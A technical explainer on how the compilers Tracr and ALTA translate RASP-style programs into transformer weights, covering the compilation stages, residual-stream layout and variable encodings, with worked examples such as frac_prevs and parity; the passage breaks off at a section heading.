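# How compilers such as Tracr and ALTA turn RASP-style programs into transformer weights

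## What it means to compile a program into a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols (tokens) and computes an output at every position. Nearly all large language models are transformers. What a transformer computes depends on its weights, the numbers in its matrices. Ordinarily nobody chooses these numbers directly. They come from training, in which gradient descent starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step until the network does well on a set of examples. Often nobody knows how the trained network works.

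A person writes a short program in a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer, and a compiler calculates weights with which a transformer executes that program. Two teams at Google DeepMind and Google have released such compilers. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles programs written in RASP, a small language that dates from 2021. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) builds on RASP and Tracr, and introduces a new language with loops and a compiler for it.

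### The parts of a transformer

An embedding step turns each token and its position into a vector of $d$ numbers, so a sequence of $N$ tokens becomes a table $x$ with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. A stack of layers then updates this table. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Each part computes an update from the current table and adds it to the table.

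*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which all layers communicate. The stream does no processing of its own. Since layers only add to it, whatever one layer writes into a group of dimensions stays there until another layer cancels it. The stream therefore acts as shared memory of size $d$, which makes it the obvious place for a compiler to keep a program's variables. The compiler assigns each variable some dimensions, where one layer writes its value and later layers read it.

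Attention moves information from one position to another. An attention layer has several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs separately to the stream. The usual description of a head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. Elhage and colleagues multiply these together in pairs, and Lindner and colleagues adopt the same form for Tracr:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

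$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(x\,W_{QK}\,x^{\top}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}(x) = A\,x\,W_{OV}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The product $x\,W_{QK}\,x^{\top}$ is an $N \times N$ table of scores, in which the entry $s_{ij}$ measures how well the content of position $j$ suits position $i$. The softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

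$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{s_{ij'}}}$$

If a row of scores is 100, 100 and 0, the softmax turns it into weights of a half, a half and practically zero. Row $i$ of $A$ contains the weights that position $i$ gives to each position. The OV matrix determines which dimensions of the source vector the head reads and which dimensions at the destination it writes to. The QK matrix, which determines the scores, is independent of the OV matrix, so either can change without the other. A compiler can therefore use one line of the program to set which positions a head attends to and a different line to set what it copies.

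The MLP does the rest of the calculation. In Tracr, it is $\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sigma(xW_1)W_2$, where $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. It applies the same function to each row of $x$ separately, so it can perform complicated calculations on the information already at a position but cannot bring in information from other positions.

### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, proposed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) because the transformer lacked an abstract machine for reasoning about its computations. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence token by token, have the finite automaton for this purpose. Given an input of length $n$, a RASP program handles only sequences of length $n$ and tables of size $n \times n$.

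A variable in RASP is called an s-op, short for sequence operator. Strictly, an s-op is a function that maps the input to a sequence with one value per position, but it can usually be thought of as the sequence itself. The basic s-ops are `tokens` and `indices`. On the input "hey", `tokens` is [h, e, y] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2]. Elementwise operations combine s-ops position by position, so `indices + 1` is [1, 2, 3] and `tokens == "e"` is [F, T, F]. A constant is treated as an s-op with the same value at every position.

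RASP uses `select` and `aggregate` together to carry values from one position to another, which the operations above can't do. `select` takes two s-ops, the keys and the queries, and a predicate, which is a yes-or-no test on two values. It returns a selector, a table of zeros and ones that marks which positions each position reads from. `aggregate` takes a selector and an s-op and, for each position, averages the s-op's values over the marked positions.

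Lindner and colleagues give an example on the input "abc" that one can work through by hand. The keys are `indices`, that is [0, 1, 2], the queries are the fixed sequence [1, 0, 2], and the test is "key less than query":

$$\texttt{select(indices, [1,0,2], <)} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The top row belongs to position 0, whose query is 1. Of the keys 0, 1 and 2, only 0 is less than 1, so the row has a single 1, in the column of position 0. Position 1 has the query 0, and no key is less than 0, so its row is all zeros. Position 2 has the query 2, and the keys 0 and 1 are both less than 2, so its row has a 1 in the columns of positions 0 and 1. Aggregating the values [10, 20, 30] with this selector averages the values that each row selects. Position 0 gets 10. Position 1 has nothing to average and gets the default value, 0. Position 2 gets the mean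 of 10 and 20. The result is [10, 0, 15].

The example and every selector below follow Tracr's convention: the first argument of `select` supplies the keys, the second supplies the queries, and each row of the selector belongs to a query position. Weiss and colleagues also put keys first, and the rows in their worked examples are queries, but the general formula in their informal overview swaps the two indices. Shaw and colleagues write the query first. A reader who moves between the papers can easily transpose a matrix without noticing.

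Letters can't be averaged, so when a row marks exactly one position, RASP returns that position's value unchanged. This lets a program move tokens between positions, not just numbers. Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the ones in each row of a selector. For the table above, it gives [1, 0, 2]. Applied to `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` on the word "hello", it gives [1, 1, 2, 2, 1], the number of times each letter occurs. Weiss and colleagues derive `selector_width` from the other operations, while Tracr treats it as basic and compiles it to one attention layer and one MLP layer.

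RASP's restrictions are deliberate and reflect the transformer architecture. It has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether a selector picks a pair of positions can depend only on the values at those two positions, because an attention score depends only on the two vectors it compares.

### From operations to parts of the network

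The program that reverses a sequence is three lines long:

```
opp_index = length - indices - 1
flip = select(indices, opp_index, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On "hey", `length` is 3 at every position and `opp_index` is [2, 1, 0]. The query at position 0 is 2, which matches only the key at position 2, so `flip` has its ones along the diagonal from top right to bottom left. Aggregating `tokens` with `flip` gives "yeh". To compute `length`, Weiss and colleagues take an s-op that is 1 at the first position and 0 at all others, average it over the whole sequence, and take the reciprocal. For three letters, the average is 1/3 and the reciprocal is 3.

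A transformer could do the same with two layers of one head each, which is also the size Weiss and colleagues derive for this program. The head in the first layer spreads its attention evenly over all positions and writes 1/3 into the residual stream at each of them. The MLP of that layer turns 1/3 into 3 and subtracts to get `opp_index`. In the second layer, the head's QK matrix compares the `opp_index` at one position with the index at another, which produces the pattern `flip`, and its OV matrix copies the token.

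Both compilers build on this correspondence. An s-op corresponds to part of the contents of the residual stream, an elementwise operation to an MLP, a selector to an attention pattern, and `aggregate` to what the head copies using that pattern. As Lindner and colleagues note, each of these matches is only rough. RASP allows any elementwise function, but an MLP can in general only approximate one, and may need a great many neurons to do it. A selector contains exact zeros and ones, but softmax weights only come close to zero. The empty row in the "abc" example is harder to reproduce, because softmax weights must add up to 1 and a head therefore cannot attend to nothing. Tracr has to put a BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token at the start of every input, which such a head can attend to harmlessly.

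Weiss and colleagues' software traces the flow of a program and reports how many layers and heads it needs. They left the derivation of the actual weight matrices outside the scope of their paper, and Tracr adds that step.

### Compiling, training and calling a tool

A user gives Tracr a RASP program, a vocabulary and a maximum length. In an example from the software's documentation, DeepMind compiles the reverse program for the vocabulary {1, 2, 3} and a maximum length of 5, then runs the resulting network on BOS, 1, 2, 3 and gets back BOS, 3, 2, 1. Tracr translates the program into an intermediate representation called Craft and computes every matrix directly, with "no gradient descent required". The output is an ordinary set of weights, which a standard decoder-only transformer (the GPT type) can use if it has no layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in most real models.

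Shaw and colleagues state the requirement on a compiler as a formula. Let $I(P, \mathbf{x})$ be the result of executing program $P$ symbolically on input $\mathbf{x}$, and let $T(\mathbf{x}, \theta)$ be the output of a transformer with weights $\theta$. The compiler is a function $C$ such that

$$\theta = C(P) \quad\text{and}\quad T(\mathbf{x}, \theta) \approx I(P, \mathbf{x}) \ \text{ for all inputs } \mathbf{x}$$

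The approximation is only numerical. The requirement "for all inputs" already distinguishes compiling from training, because training fits the network to a sample of inputs, and one has to find out afterwards how it behaves on the rest.

Even a trained network that matched the program on every input would not be a compiled version of it, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The benchmark in *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) includes two RASP programs, both compiled with Tracr, that detect an "a" next to a "b" in different ways. The two networks agree at all 98 positions in the 30 strings of one to four letters from {a, b}. We know a compiled network's mechanism because we wrote it, whereas training on a program's outputs determines at most the network's behaviour. Weiss and colleagues tried an intermediate approach on three of their tasks, adding a term to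 the training loss that pulled the network's attention patterns towards those of the RASP program. The networks reached accuracies above 99% with similar-looking patterns. But the weights still came from gradient descent, and a similar-looking pattern is weaker evidence of the mechanism than a matrix derived from the program.

Compiling also differs from letting a language model run code. A model that calls a tool only writes a request. The surrounding software pauses the model, runs the computation in an ordinary interpreter, and inserts the answer into the text. In a compiled transformer, every step of the program takes place in the network's matrix multiplications, and a researcher can stop after any layer and read the variables. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) makes the same distinction between circuits in the weights and calls to a host interpreter, but it puts its circuits into existing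 language models, whereas Tracr builds a small network from scratch. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) groups RASP, Tracr and ALTA as a single line of work called "neural compilation", a name also used for separate research.

### What the compilers are for

The reason to compile a program into a transformer is to get a network whose workings are known in advance, even if the task, such as reversing a list, doesn't need a transformer. Tracr and ALTA produce such networks for different purposes.

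Lindner and colleagues designed Tracr with interpretability research in mind, which tries to recover the mechanism inside a trained network. An interpretability method can produce a plausible explanation of a network, but researchers have no independent account to check it against. Lindner and colleagues compare this to inventing a microscope lens without ever having pointed it at a familiar shape. A compiled network can serve as the familiar shape because the program it came from is the correct explanation of how it works.

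Researchers took up the idea quickly. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tested an algorithm that searches a network for a circuit, the subset of connections responsible for some behaviour. They ran it on two Tracr networks, one that computes the proportion of "x" in the input and one that reverses lists. The correct circuits have 10 and 15 connections, and the algorithm recovered both perfectly when it replaced discarded connections with zeros. This is a good result, but I would not infer much about real models from it if Lindner and colleagues are right about their own compiler.

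They point out that compiled networks are easier to interpret than learned ones because each variable has its own dimensions, and they advise treating tests of interpretability methods on compiled networks as a minimum bar. Failure on a compiled network is a reason to doubt a method, but a method that passes still needs to be tested on other networks.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a measure of whether two networks use the same algorithm that doesn't require describing the algorithm first. To calibrate it, they needed networks whose algorithms were already known, so they wrote six RASP solutions to one task, deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, and hard-coded each as a transformer. Four of the solutions sort the numbers and two count them. From each transformer they generated 100 variants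 with the same underlying algorithm. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the measure detected the similarity between related algorithms as well as the individual algorithms.

Compiled networks can also serve as templates for more realistic ones. To build a benchmark, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) started with 30 candidate tasks, used Tracr to supply the correct circuits, and trained more conventional transformers to implement them. Only 8 tasks made it into the benchmark. For 21 others, the trained network failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, and the remaining program did not compile within the time limit.

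Shaw and colleagues wanted constructive proofs of what transformers can compute, which produce suitable weights rather than only establish that they exist. Writing such a proof used to mean specifying matrices by hand. RASP had already made this easier. An earlier team had hand-built a transformer that recognises strings in which each type of bracket balances separately, so that "([)]" counts as balanced. Weiss and colleagues expressed the same solution for two bracket types as a short program, and their software inferred the same two layers and three heads as the hand-built version. A compiler also produces the weights from the program, and one can check the resulting network by running it. Shaw and colleagues used ALTA to show that a transformer can compute parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones) and add numbers of any length, without writing out intermediate steps as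 text.

Failing to find a program for a task does not show that transformers cannot do it, because ALTA's compiler, according to Shaw and colleagues, reaches only a relatively small part of the space of possible weights. A successful construction also does not show that training would arrive at those weights. ALTA was built partly to study this gap between what transformers can express and what they learn. When a trained network fails on a task that a compiled one solves, researchers can train again with the program's intermediate values as additional targets and see whether the network then learns the algorithm.

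## From program to layers and residual-stream subspaces

The main worked example for Tracr is a program called `frac_prevs`. At each position it computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The selector `prevs` lets each position read from itself and every position before it, so the tokens so far include the current one. On "xacx" the result is [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2].

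Lindner and colleagues divide Tracr's work into six stages. The compiler traces the program into a graph, infers which values each s-op can take, translates the operations into blocks of weights, assigns the blocks to layers, builds a complete model in Craft, and assembles the final matrices. A three-line RASP program is enough to show that most of a compiled network's size has little to do with the calculation itself.

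### Tracing the program and inferring values

Tracr implements RASP as a Python library. Running the three lines above creates objects that record which expressions depend on which, but does not process any input. The compiler starts at the output and works backwards through everything the output depends on, making one node for each expression. For `frac_prevs` this gives five nodes. Two of them, `tokens` and `indices`, are the graph's sources because they depend on nothing. An arrow runs from `tokens` to `is_x` and another from `indices` to `prevs`, and `is_x` and `prevs` both lead to `frac_prevs`. Any s-op that the output does not depend on is left out of the graph and adds nothing to the compiled model.

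Next, Tracr works out the possible values of every s-op. It needs them because by default it stores a variable as a one-hot vector, with one dimension for each possible value (the categorical encoding). It can also store a variable as a number along a single dimension (the numerical encoding), which it does for `is_x` and `frac_prevs` in this program.

Since the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length $L$, and the operations are deterministic, every s-op has a finite set of values. Tracr goes through the graph in order of dependence and applies a simple rule to each kind of s-op:

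| Kind of s-op | Values that Tracr assumes |
|---|---|
| `tokens` | the vocabulary |
| `indices` | 0 to $L-1$ |
| constant | the constant |
| `selector_width` | 0 to $L$ |
| elementwise function of one s-op | the result for each value of that s-op |
| elementwise function of two s-ops | the result for every pair of values |
| `aggregate`, categorical | the values of the s-op it copies |
| `aggregate`, numerical | $v/n$ for each input value $v$ (0 or 1) and each $n$ from 1 to $L$ |

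Selectors have no value set. They exist only as attention weights inside a head, and the network never stores them in the residual stream.

These rules often give more values than can occur. The rule for two s-ops treats them as independent, even if they are the same s-op. One of the tests in Tracr's code adds an s-op with the values 1 and 2 to itself. The sum can only be 2 or 4, but Tracr also pairs 1 with 2 and gets {2, 3, 4}. For the list-reversing program with a maximum length of 5, Tracr computes ranges of 0 to 5 for `length` and 0 to 4 for `indices`, so the range for `opp_index = length - indices - 1` is −5 to 4. On real inputs `opp_index` is never negative, so five of its ten dimensions always stay at zero. The network still gives the right answers but is wider than it needs to be.

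Lindner and colleagues write that their heuristics always find a superset of the true values, but the released code can miss values for averages. With a maximum length of 3, the last rule in the table gives {0, 1/3, 1/2, 1}, but on the input "xxy" the fraction at the last position is 2/3. The test for this rule uses a maximum length of 2, for which the list is complete. Omitting 2/3 is harmless in `frac_prevs`, because the fraction takes up one dimension whatever its values are, and no later operation reads it. If the program applied another function to the fraction, Tracr would build that function's MLP around the listed values, which do not include 2/3.

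Value inference also explains why a compiled network works for only one vocabulary and one maximum length, although the RASP program has neither limit. The network has no dimension for a token outside its vocabulary and no embedding for a position beyond its maximum. To add either one, the user has to recompile the program rather than just add a row to the embedding table, because the new value can affect every s-op downstream. For example, raising the maximum length of the reversing program from 5 to 6 adds two values to `opp_index`, and therefore two dimensions that the MLPs and heads around it have to handle.

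ALTA's compiler also requires the number of possible input values and positions. But a program can omit position embeddings if none of its variables is initialized from a position, and it then needs no maximum length.

### Translating operations into Craft

In the third stage, Tracr converts the nodes one at a time into blocks of weights, following the correspondence between RASP operations and parts of the network. A selector and the `aggregate` that uses it share one attention head. Tracr therefore compiles `frac_prevs` into two blocks, an MLP for `is_x` and an attention head for `prevs` and `frac_prevs`. It also merges consecutive elementwise operations, so multiplying `indices` by 3 and then adding 1 takes one MLP rather than two.

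At this point the compiler cannot write down the final matrices because it has not decided how wide the residual stream will be or which column will hold which variable. It therefore uses an intermediate representation called Craft, which Lindner and colleagues compare to an assembly language. A vector space in Craft is a list of named dimensions, such as `tokens:x`, `indices:0` and `is_x`, and a linear map is defined by where it sends each one. The main map in the `is_x` block sends `tokens:x` to `is_x` and every other token dimension to zero. Its matrix has one nonzero entry, and the compiler can leave that entry's row and column undecided until the layout exists.

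The names also connect the blocks. The MLP writes to a dimension called `is_x`, and the head reads from a dimension with the same name. When Craft joins the spaces of the two blocks, it merges dimensions that share a name, so the head reads the MLP's output. A model in Craft already runs. In the software's documentation, Lindner and colleagues describe it as essentially a working model that does its linear algebra in Craft instead of in the numerical libraries JAX and Haiku.

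Tracr translates each node in isolation, so it misses simplifications that involve two nodes. In this program, `is_x` is 1 exactly where `tokens:x` is 1. One attention head could therefore implement the whole program by averaging `tokens:x` directly and writing the result to `frac_prevs`, which would make the MLP unnecessary. Someone writing the weights by hand would probably notice this.

### Assigning blocks to layers

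The compiler has to place every block after the blocks whose output it reads. Ideally, it would find the smallest network that satisfies this condition, but that is a combinatorial optimisation problem, which Tracr does not try to solve exactly.

Instead, it computes the longest path from the input to each block, counting s-ops along the way but not selectors. The length of this path is the block's depth. `is_x` has depth 1. Two paths lead to `frac_prevs`: the one from `indices` through the selector has length 1, and the one from `tokens` through `is_x` has length 2, so the depth is 2. Tracr then puts blocks of depth 1 in layer 1, blocks of depth 2 in layer 2, and so on, with heads in the attention part and elementwise operations in the MLP:

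| Layer | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | `is_x` |
| 2 | `frac_prevs` | empty |

Half of the parts do nothing. The program needs an MLP first and a head second, while the architecture always begins with attention and ends with an MLP. Tracr fills the gaps with no-ops, parts that add zero to the residual stream and so leave it unchanged. (Lindner and colleagues count attention and MLP as separate layers. In their terms the model has four layers, and the first and last are no-ops.)

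Placing a block by its longest path ensures that the network has already computed everything the block depends on, but it can put the block later than necessary. Tracr's code corrects for this only when all the blocks at one depth are heads and all the blocks at the next are MLPs, in which case they share a layer. Some programs still get more layers than they need. Suppose head A and MLP C both read the input, MLP B reads the output of A, and head D reads the outputs of B and C. Two layers are enough, with A in the first attention part, B and C side by side in the first MLP, and D in the second attention part. Tracr uses three layers because A and C have depth 1, B has depth 2 and D has depth 3, and B cannot share A's layer when C, an MLP, is also at depth 1.

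According to a comment in the code, the heuristic catches only very basic opportunities. Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing it with a constraint solver. The extra layers add little overhead in networks of this size and do not change the output.

### Laying out the residual stream

In the fifth stage Tracr decides how wide the residual stream is and what goes where. It gives each s-op its own subspace and makes the stream the direct sum of these subspaces. For `frac_prevs`, with the number of dimensions underneath:

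$$\underbrace{R_{\text{tokens}}}_{6} \oplus \underbrace{R_{\text{indices}}}_{5} \oplus \underbrace{R_{\text{one}}}_{1} \oplus \underbrace{R_{\text{is\_x}}}_{1} \oplus \underbrace{R_{\text{frac\_prevs}}}_{1} \qquad (14 \text{ in total})$$

This direct sum lays the vectors end to end, so each coordinate of the residual stream belongs to exactly one variable. Because the subspaces are orthogonal, writing to one variable cannot change another. They are also axis-aligned, so anyone with the list of names can read a variable from its coordinates without first finding the right direction.

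Lindner and colleagues report that 12 of the 14 dimensions hold the input embeddings. The vocabulary in their example, {a, b, c, x}, takes up four. Tracr adds a dimension for the BOS token, and the released code adds another for a padding token for short inputs. One dimension, `one`, is 1 at every position, and the network uses it as a constant. This leaves five for `indices`, which corresponds to a maximum length of 5. The other two of the 14 dimensions hold the program's own variables, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

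On the input BOS, x, a, c, x, these two dimensions develop as follows. The columns give the values at the four letters:

| After | `is_x` | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|
| embedding | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| attention 1 (no-op) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| MLP 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| attention 2 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 (no-op) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

The other twelve dimensions keep the values the embedding gave them. For example, at the letter "a", `tokens:a`, `indices:1` and `one` stay 1 throughout. The index is 1 even though "a" is the third token, because the BOS token has no index and the first letter has index 0. After the last layer, the output step reads the result only from `frac_prevs`.

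More generally, for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a maximum length of $L$, the width of a compiled network is

$$d = (V + 2) + L + 1 + \sum_{s} d_s$$

where the sum runs over the s-ops that the program computes, and $d_s$ is 1 for a numerical s-op and the number of inferred values for a categorical one. (Each `selector_width` needs one more dimension for an intermediate result.) For `frac_prevs` this comes to $V + L + 5$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of 1,000, the same three lines would compile to a residual stream of 51,005 dimensions, and still only two of them would hold anything the program computes.

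Tracr reserves every subspace in every layer. The dimension for `frac_prevs` stays at zero until the second attention part writes to it, and `tokens:a` holds its value to the end although no part of the network uses it. This is wasteful, and Lindner and colleagues list it among the compiler's limitations. They also trained a projection that compressed this network's 14 dimensions into 6 without hurting its performance. The layout does help people who study the network, because no value is erased and the residual stream after the last layer contains every intermediate value of the program as well as the result.

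### Assembling the matrices

Once the layout has given each named dimension a number, Tracr can turn the Craft model into ordinary arrays. It combines MLPs that share a layer into one larger MLP, in which each keeps its own hidden units, and it combines heads in the same layer into a single multi-head attention block. In `frac_prevs` there is nothing to combine.

Tracr then splits each QK matrix into query and key matrices, and each OV matrix into value and output matrices, because standard implementations expect four. Lindner and colleagues point out that a proper factorisation would give smaller matrices. Finally, Tracr adjusts the shapes of the arrays and sets the number of layers, the width and the other dimensions of the transformer to fit. Only this sixth and last stage depends on a particular transformer library, so it is the only one a programmer has to rewrite to produce weights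 for a different implementation.

### Reusing storage

Tracr has no counterpart to register allocation, the step in which a compiler for an ordinary processor assigns a program's variables to registers, the storage places that instructions work on directly. Such a compiler has far less room than Tracr does, because a processor has perhaps a few dozen registers while a program may have thousands of variables. The compiler therefore determines when the program writes and last reads each variable, and lets two variables share a register if their periods of use do not overlap.

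Sharing a dimension between variables in a transformer is harder than sharing a register in a processor, because writing to a register replaces what was there, whereas writing to the residual stream adds to it. Suppose Tracr put `frac_prevs` into the dimension of `is_x`, which nothing reads after the second attention part. At the last letter of "xacx", the dimension already contains 1. The head adds 1/2, so the output is 3/2 instead of 1/2. Some other part of the network would have to subtract the old 1, so reusing the dimension saves width but requires extra computation.

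Tracr does subtract in one special case. The head it builds for `selector_width` leaves an unwanted number at the BOS position, and the next MLP removes it.

An ALTA program declares a fixed set of variables at the start, and each layer normally updates them by subtracting the old values and adding the new ones. The parity program that Shaw and colleagues use as their main example passes a running result from left to right, one position per layer. Each position stores its current parity, a flag for whether it is done, its own index and the index of its left neighbour. Two attention heads fetch the neighbour's parity and flag and store them as `parity_left` and `done_left`. For strings of up to $N$ bits, this takes $2N + 8$ dimensions: two for each of the four yes-or-no variables and $N$ for each of the two indices. The width does not depend on how many layers the network runs. In RASP, the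 same procedure would need new s-ops for the result of every step, and Tracr would give each of them new dimensions.

To change a variable from one value to another, ALTA's MLP adds −1 to the dimension of the old value and +1 to the dimension of the new one. Shaw and colleagues work through a case in which the current bit is 1 and the left neighbour has finished with parity 1. Two ones make an even number, so the new parity should be 0:

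| | `parity` = 0 | `parity` = 1 | `parity_left` = 0 | `parity_left` = 1 | `done` = 0 | `done` = 1 | `done_left` = 0 | `done_left` = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the MLP | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MLP output | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is again a valid state, in which `parity` is 0 and `done` is 1. The dimensions of `parity_left` and `done_left` are now all zero, which represents a null value in ALTA. The compiler includes rules that clear these variables in every layer because the heads write to the same dimensions in the next layer. If `parity_left` kept its old value, the head would add the new value to it, and the result would not be a one-hot vector.

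Each ALTA transition rule must include the old value of the variable it changes as one of its conditions, because otherwise the compiler could not determine which dimension should receive the −1.

Overwriting also erases intermediate values that Tracr would keep. After the last layer of the parity network, the earlier values of `parity` are gone, so a researcher has to read the residual stream after every layer to follow the calculation.

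### How narrow the stream can be

Tracr's width depends on the vocabulary and the maximum length because of how it stores tokens and positions, and other constructions avoid this. C-RASP is a variant of RASP in which every variable is either a truth value or a count, for instance the number of opening brackets up to the current position. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, give the width of a transformer that implements a C-RASP program $\mathcal{P}$ as

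$$2\,|\mathcal{P}| + O(1)$$

where $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of subformulas, which is to say variables, in the program. Their program for recognising balanced brackets of one type has 9 variables, so it needs a width of 18 plus a constant. The maximum length does not appear in the formula at all. The vocabulary matters only through the letters that the program tests for, since each such test is a variable.

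This is an upper bound on the width a transformer needs, as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues explain, although they first phrase it as the width a transformer must have. The bound comes from a construction by Andy Yang and David Chiang, and a construction that stores variables in nearly orthogonal directions might need less width. Yang and Chiang's construction, like Tracr, reserves space for every variable, so it needs a wider network for a longer program.

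Another way to save width is to keep intermediate values out of the residual stream altogether. Chawla and Dhiman (2026) did this in *LM²* when they compiled a small trained story generator into the weights of a larger language model. The generator has three hidden layers with 4,096, 2,048 and 256 neurons, or 6,400 in all. The compiler they started from gave each neuron's output an entry in the residual stream until the next layer had read it. This already uses less width than Tracr, which would have kept the entry permanently.

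Chawla and Dhiman noticed that a neuron's output does not need its own entry in the residual stream. It can instead be the value of a hidden unit in an MLP, which no other part of the transformer can access. The MLP's second matrix then multiplies this value by all the neuron's outgoing weights at once and adds the products to the sums that the next layer needs. Only these sums enter the residual stream. They have to be exact, but the larger model's number format represents every integer exactly only up to 256, so the compiler splits each sum into parts with at most 256 positive and 256 negative weights.

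In this way, none of the 6,400 values occupies the residual stream. Chawla and Dhiman also made a change similar to register allocation. The network now builds the one-hot vectors for its memory lookups just before using them, so they take up space for less time. Together, the two changes reduced the width from 6,912 to 5,632 and the size of the complete model from 22 to 18.1 gigabytes. The width fell by 1,280 rather than 6,400, presumably because values from different layers already shared the same entries at different times and because the sums also need space.

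## Categorical and numerical encodings of variables

Most of the width of a Tracr network comes from one-hot vectors. Storing a variable as a single number takes far less space, but several operations cannot use variables stored this way, so the programmer cannot always choose the more compact encoding.

### One count, stored both ways

Let $v_1, \dots, v_m$ be the possible values of a variable, and let $e_k$ be the vector of length $m$ with a 1 in dimension $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The two encodings are then:

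$$\text{categorical: } v_k \mapsto e_k \in \mathbb{R}^m \qquad\qquad \text{numerical: } v \mapsto v \in \mathbb{R}$$

Take a count from 0 to 5, such as a `selector_width` in a network with a maximum length of 5:

| Count | Categorical | Numerical |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| 5 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 5 |

A categorical encoding uses one dimension for each value a variable can take, so a variable with six possible values needs six dimensions. A numerical encoding needs only one. For a count from 0 to 1,000, the categorical encoding needs 1,001 dimensions and the numerical encoding still needs one.

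The extra dimensions of a one-hot encoding let a matrix assign each value its own output, independently of the others. Every layer reads the stream through a matrix, and multiplying a one-hot vector by a matrix picks out one row of that matrix. For example, the column 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 gives 1 when the count is even and 0 when it is odd. When the count is encoded as a number, a matrix can only multiply it by a constant, and add another constant if it also reads the dimension `one`. Testing whether the number is even therefore takes an MLP.

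A categorical value is a label, so it can also be a letter or a pair of values. Lindner and colleagues use this to sort lists that contain duplicates. They add a small multiple of the position to each key, so two 3s might become 3.0 and 3.1, and each distinct result gets its own dimension. With five possible keys and five positions, the variable needs 25 dimensions.

The one-hot encoding doesn't need the all-zeros vector for any value, so ALTA uses it for null. The numerical encoding represents the value 0 as zero, so null and 0 have the same encoding.

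### What an attention head can read

An attention head compares a query with a key by computing a score from both. If both are one-hot, the score is a single entry of the QK matrix:

$$e_a\, W_{QK}\, e_b^{\top} = (W_{QK})_{ab}$$

For two counts from 0 to 5 this gives a table of 36 entries, which the compiler can fill with the results of any yes-or-no test. If the query $q$ and the key $k$ are single numbers, and the head can also read the constant `one`, the most general score is

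$$s(q, k) = \alpha qk + \beta q + \gamma k + \delta$$

With numerically encoded queries and keys, the attention score for a fixed query is a linear function of the key $k$. Unless all the keys tie, the largest or smallest key in the sequence gets the highest score. For example, if the keys are 1, 3 and 5, no query can score 3 above both 1 and 5. Tracr therefore supports only categorical queries and keys.

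This rule belongs to the compiler and is not a limit of attention in general. If the stream also contained $k^2$, a head could compute

$$2qk - k^2 = q^2 - (q-k)^2$$

which is largest when $k = q$. That would test two whole numbers for equality with two dimensions for the key, whatever its range. Lindner and colleagues saw a hint of a more compact solution when they used gradient descent to compress a compiled sorting network. The compressed network seemed to store each token's target position, which a head uses as a key, along a single dimension. As a straight line cannot single out a middle position, other parts of the stream presumably contributed to the scores.

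The rule for the values that a head copies is different, because the head averages them. Suppose it attends equally to two positions, one with the count 1 and the other with the count 5. With the numerical encoding the result is the mean, 3. With the categorical encoding it is

$$\tfrac12\,(0,1,0,0,0,0) + \tfrac12\,(0,0,0,0,0,1) = (0,\tfrac12,0,0,0,\tfrac12)$$

The code for 3 is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), so this vector is not the code for 3 or any other count. If the network output it, the decoding step, which picks the largest entry, would return 1 or 5 because their entries are tied.

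We can still recover the mean by multiplying each entry by the count it stands for and adding the results, which gives $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 5 = 3$. This operation is linear, so an OV matrix could in principle do it while copying, turning categorical values into a numerical mean. ALTA does not allow this because the variable a head reads and the variable it writes must both be categorical or both be numerical.

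A head can copy a categorical value safely if it reads exactly one position, because that position then has a weight of 1 and its vector is copied unchanged. Reading two positions with the same value would also work, but a compiler can rarely verify in advance that the values will match. The number of positions a selector picks can depend on the input, so a program may be correct on some inputs and wrong on others. In ALTA's symbolic interpreter, Shaw and colleagues treat a categorical result as undefined unless the head selects exactly one value, and the interpreter raises an error if a later step uses an undefined result. According to Tracr's documentation, the compiler cannot detect a few unsupported features, which can cause silent errors. Averaging categorical values is presumably one of these features.

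### Annotations in Tracr

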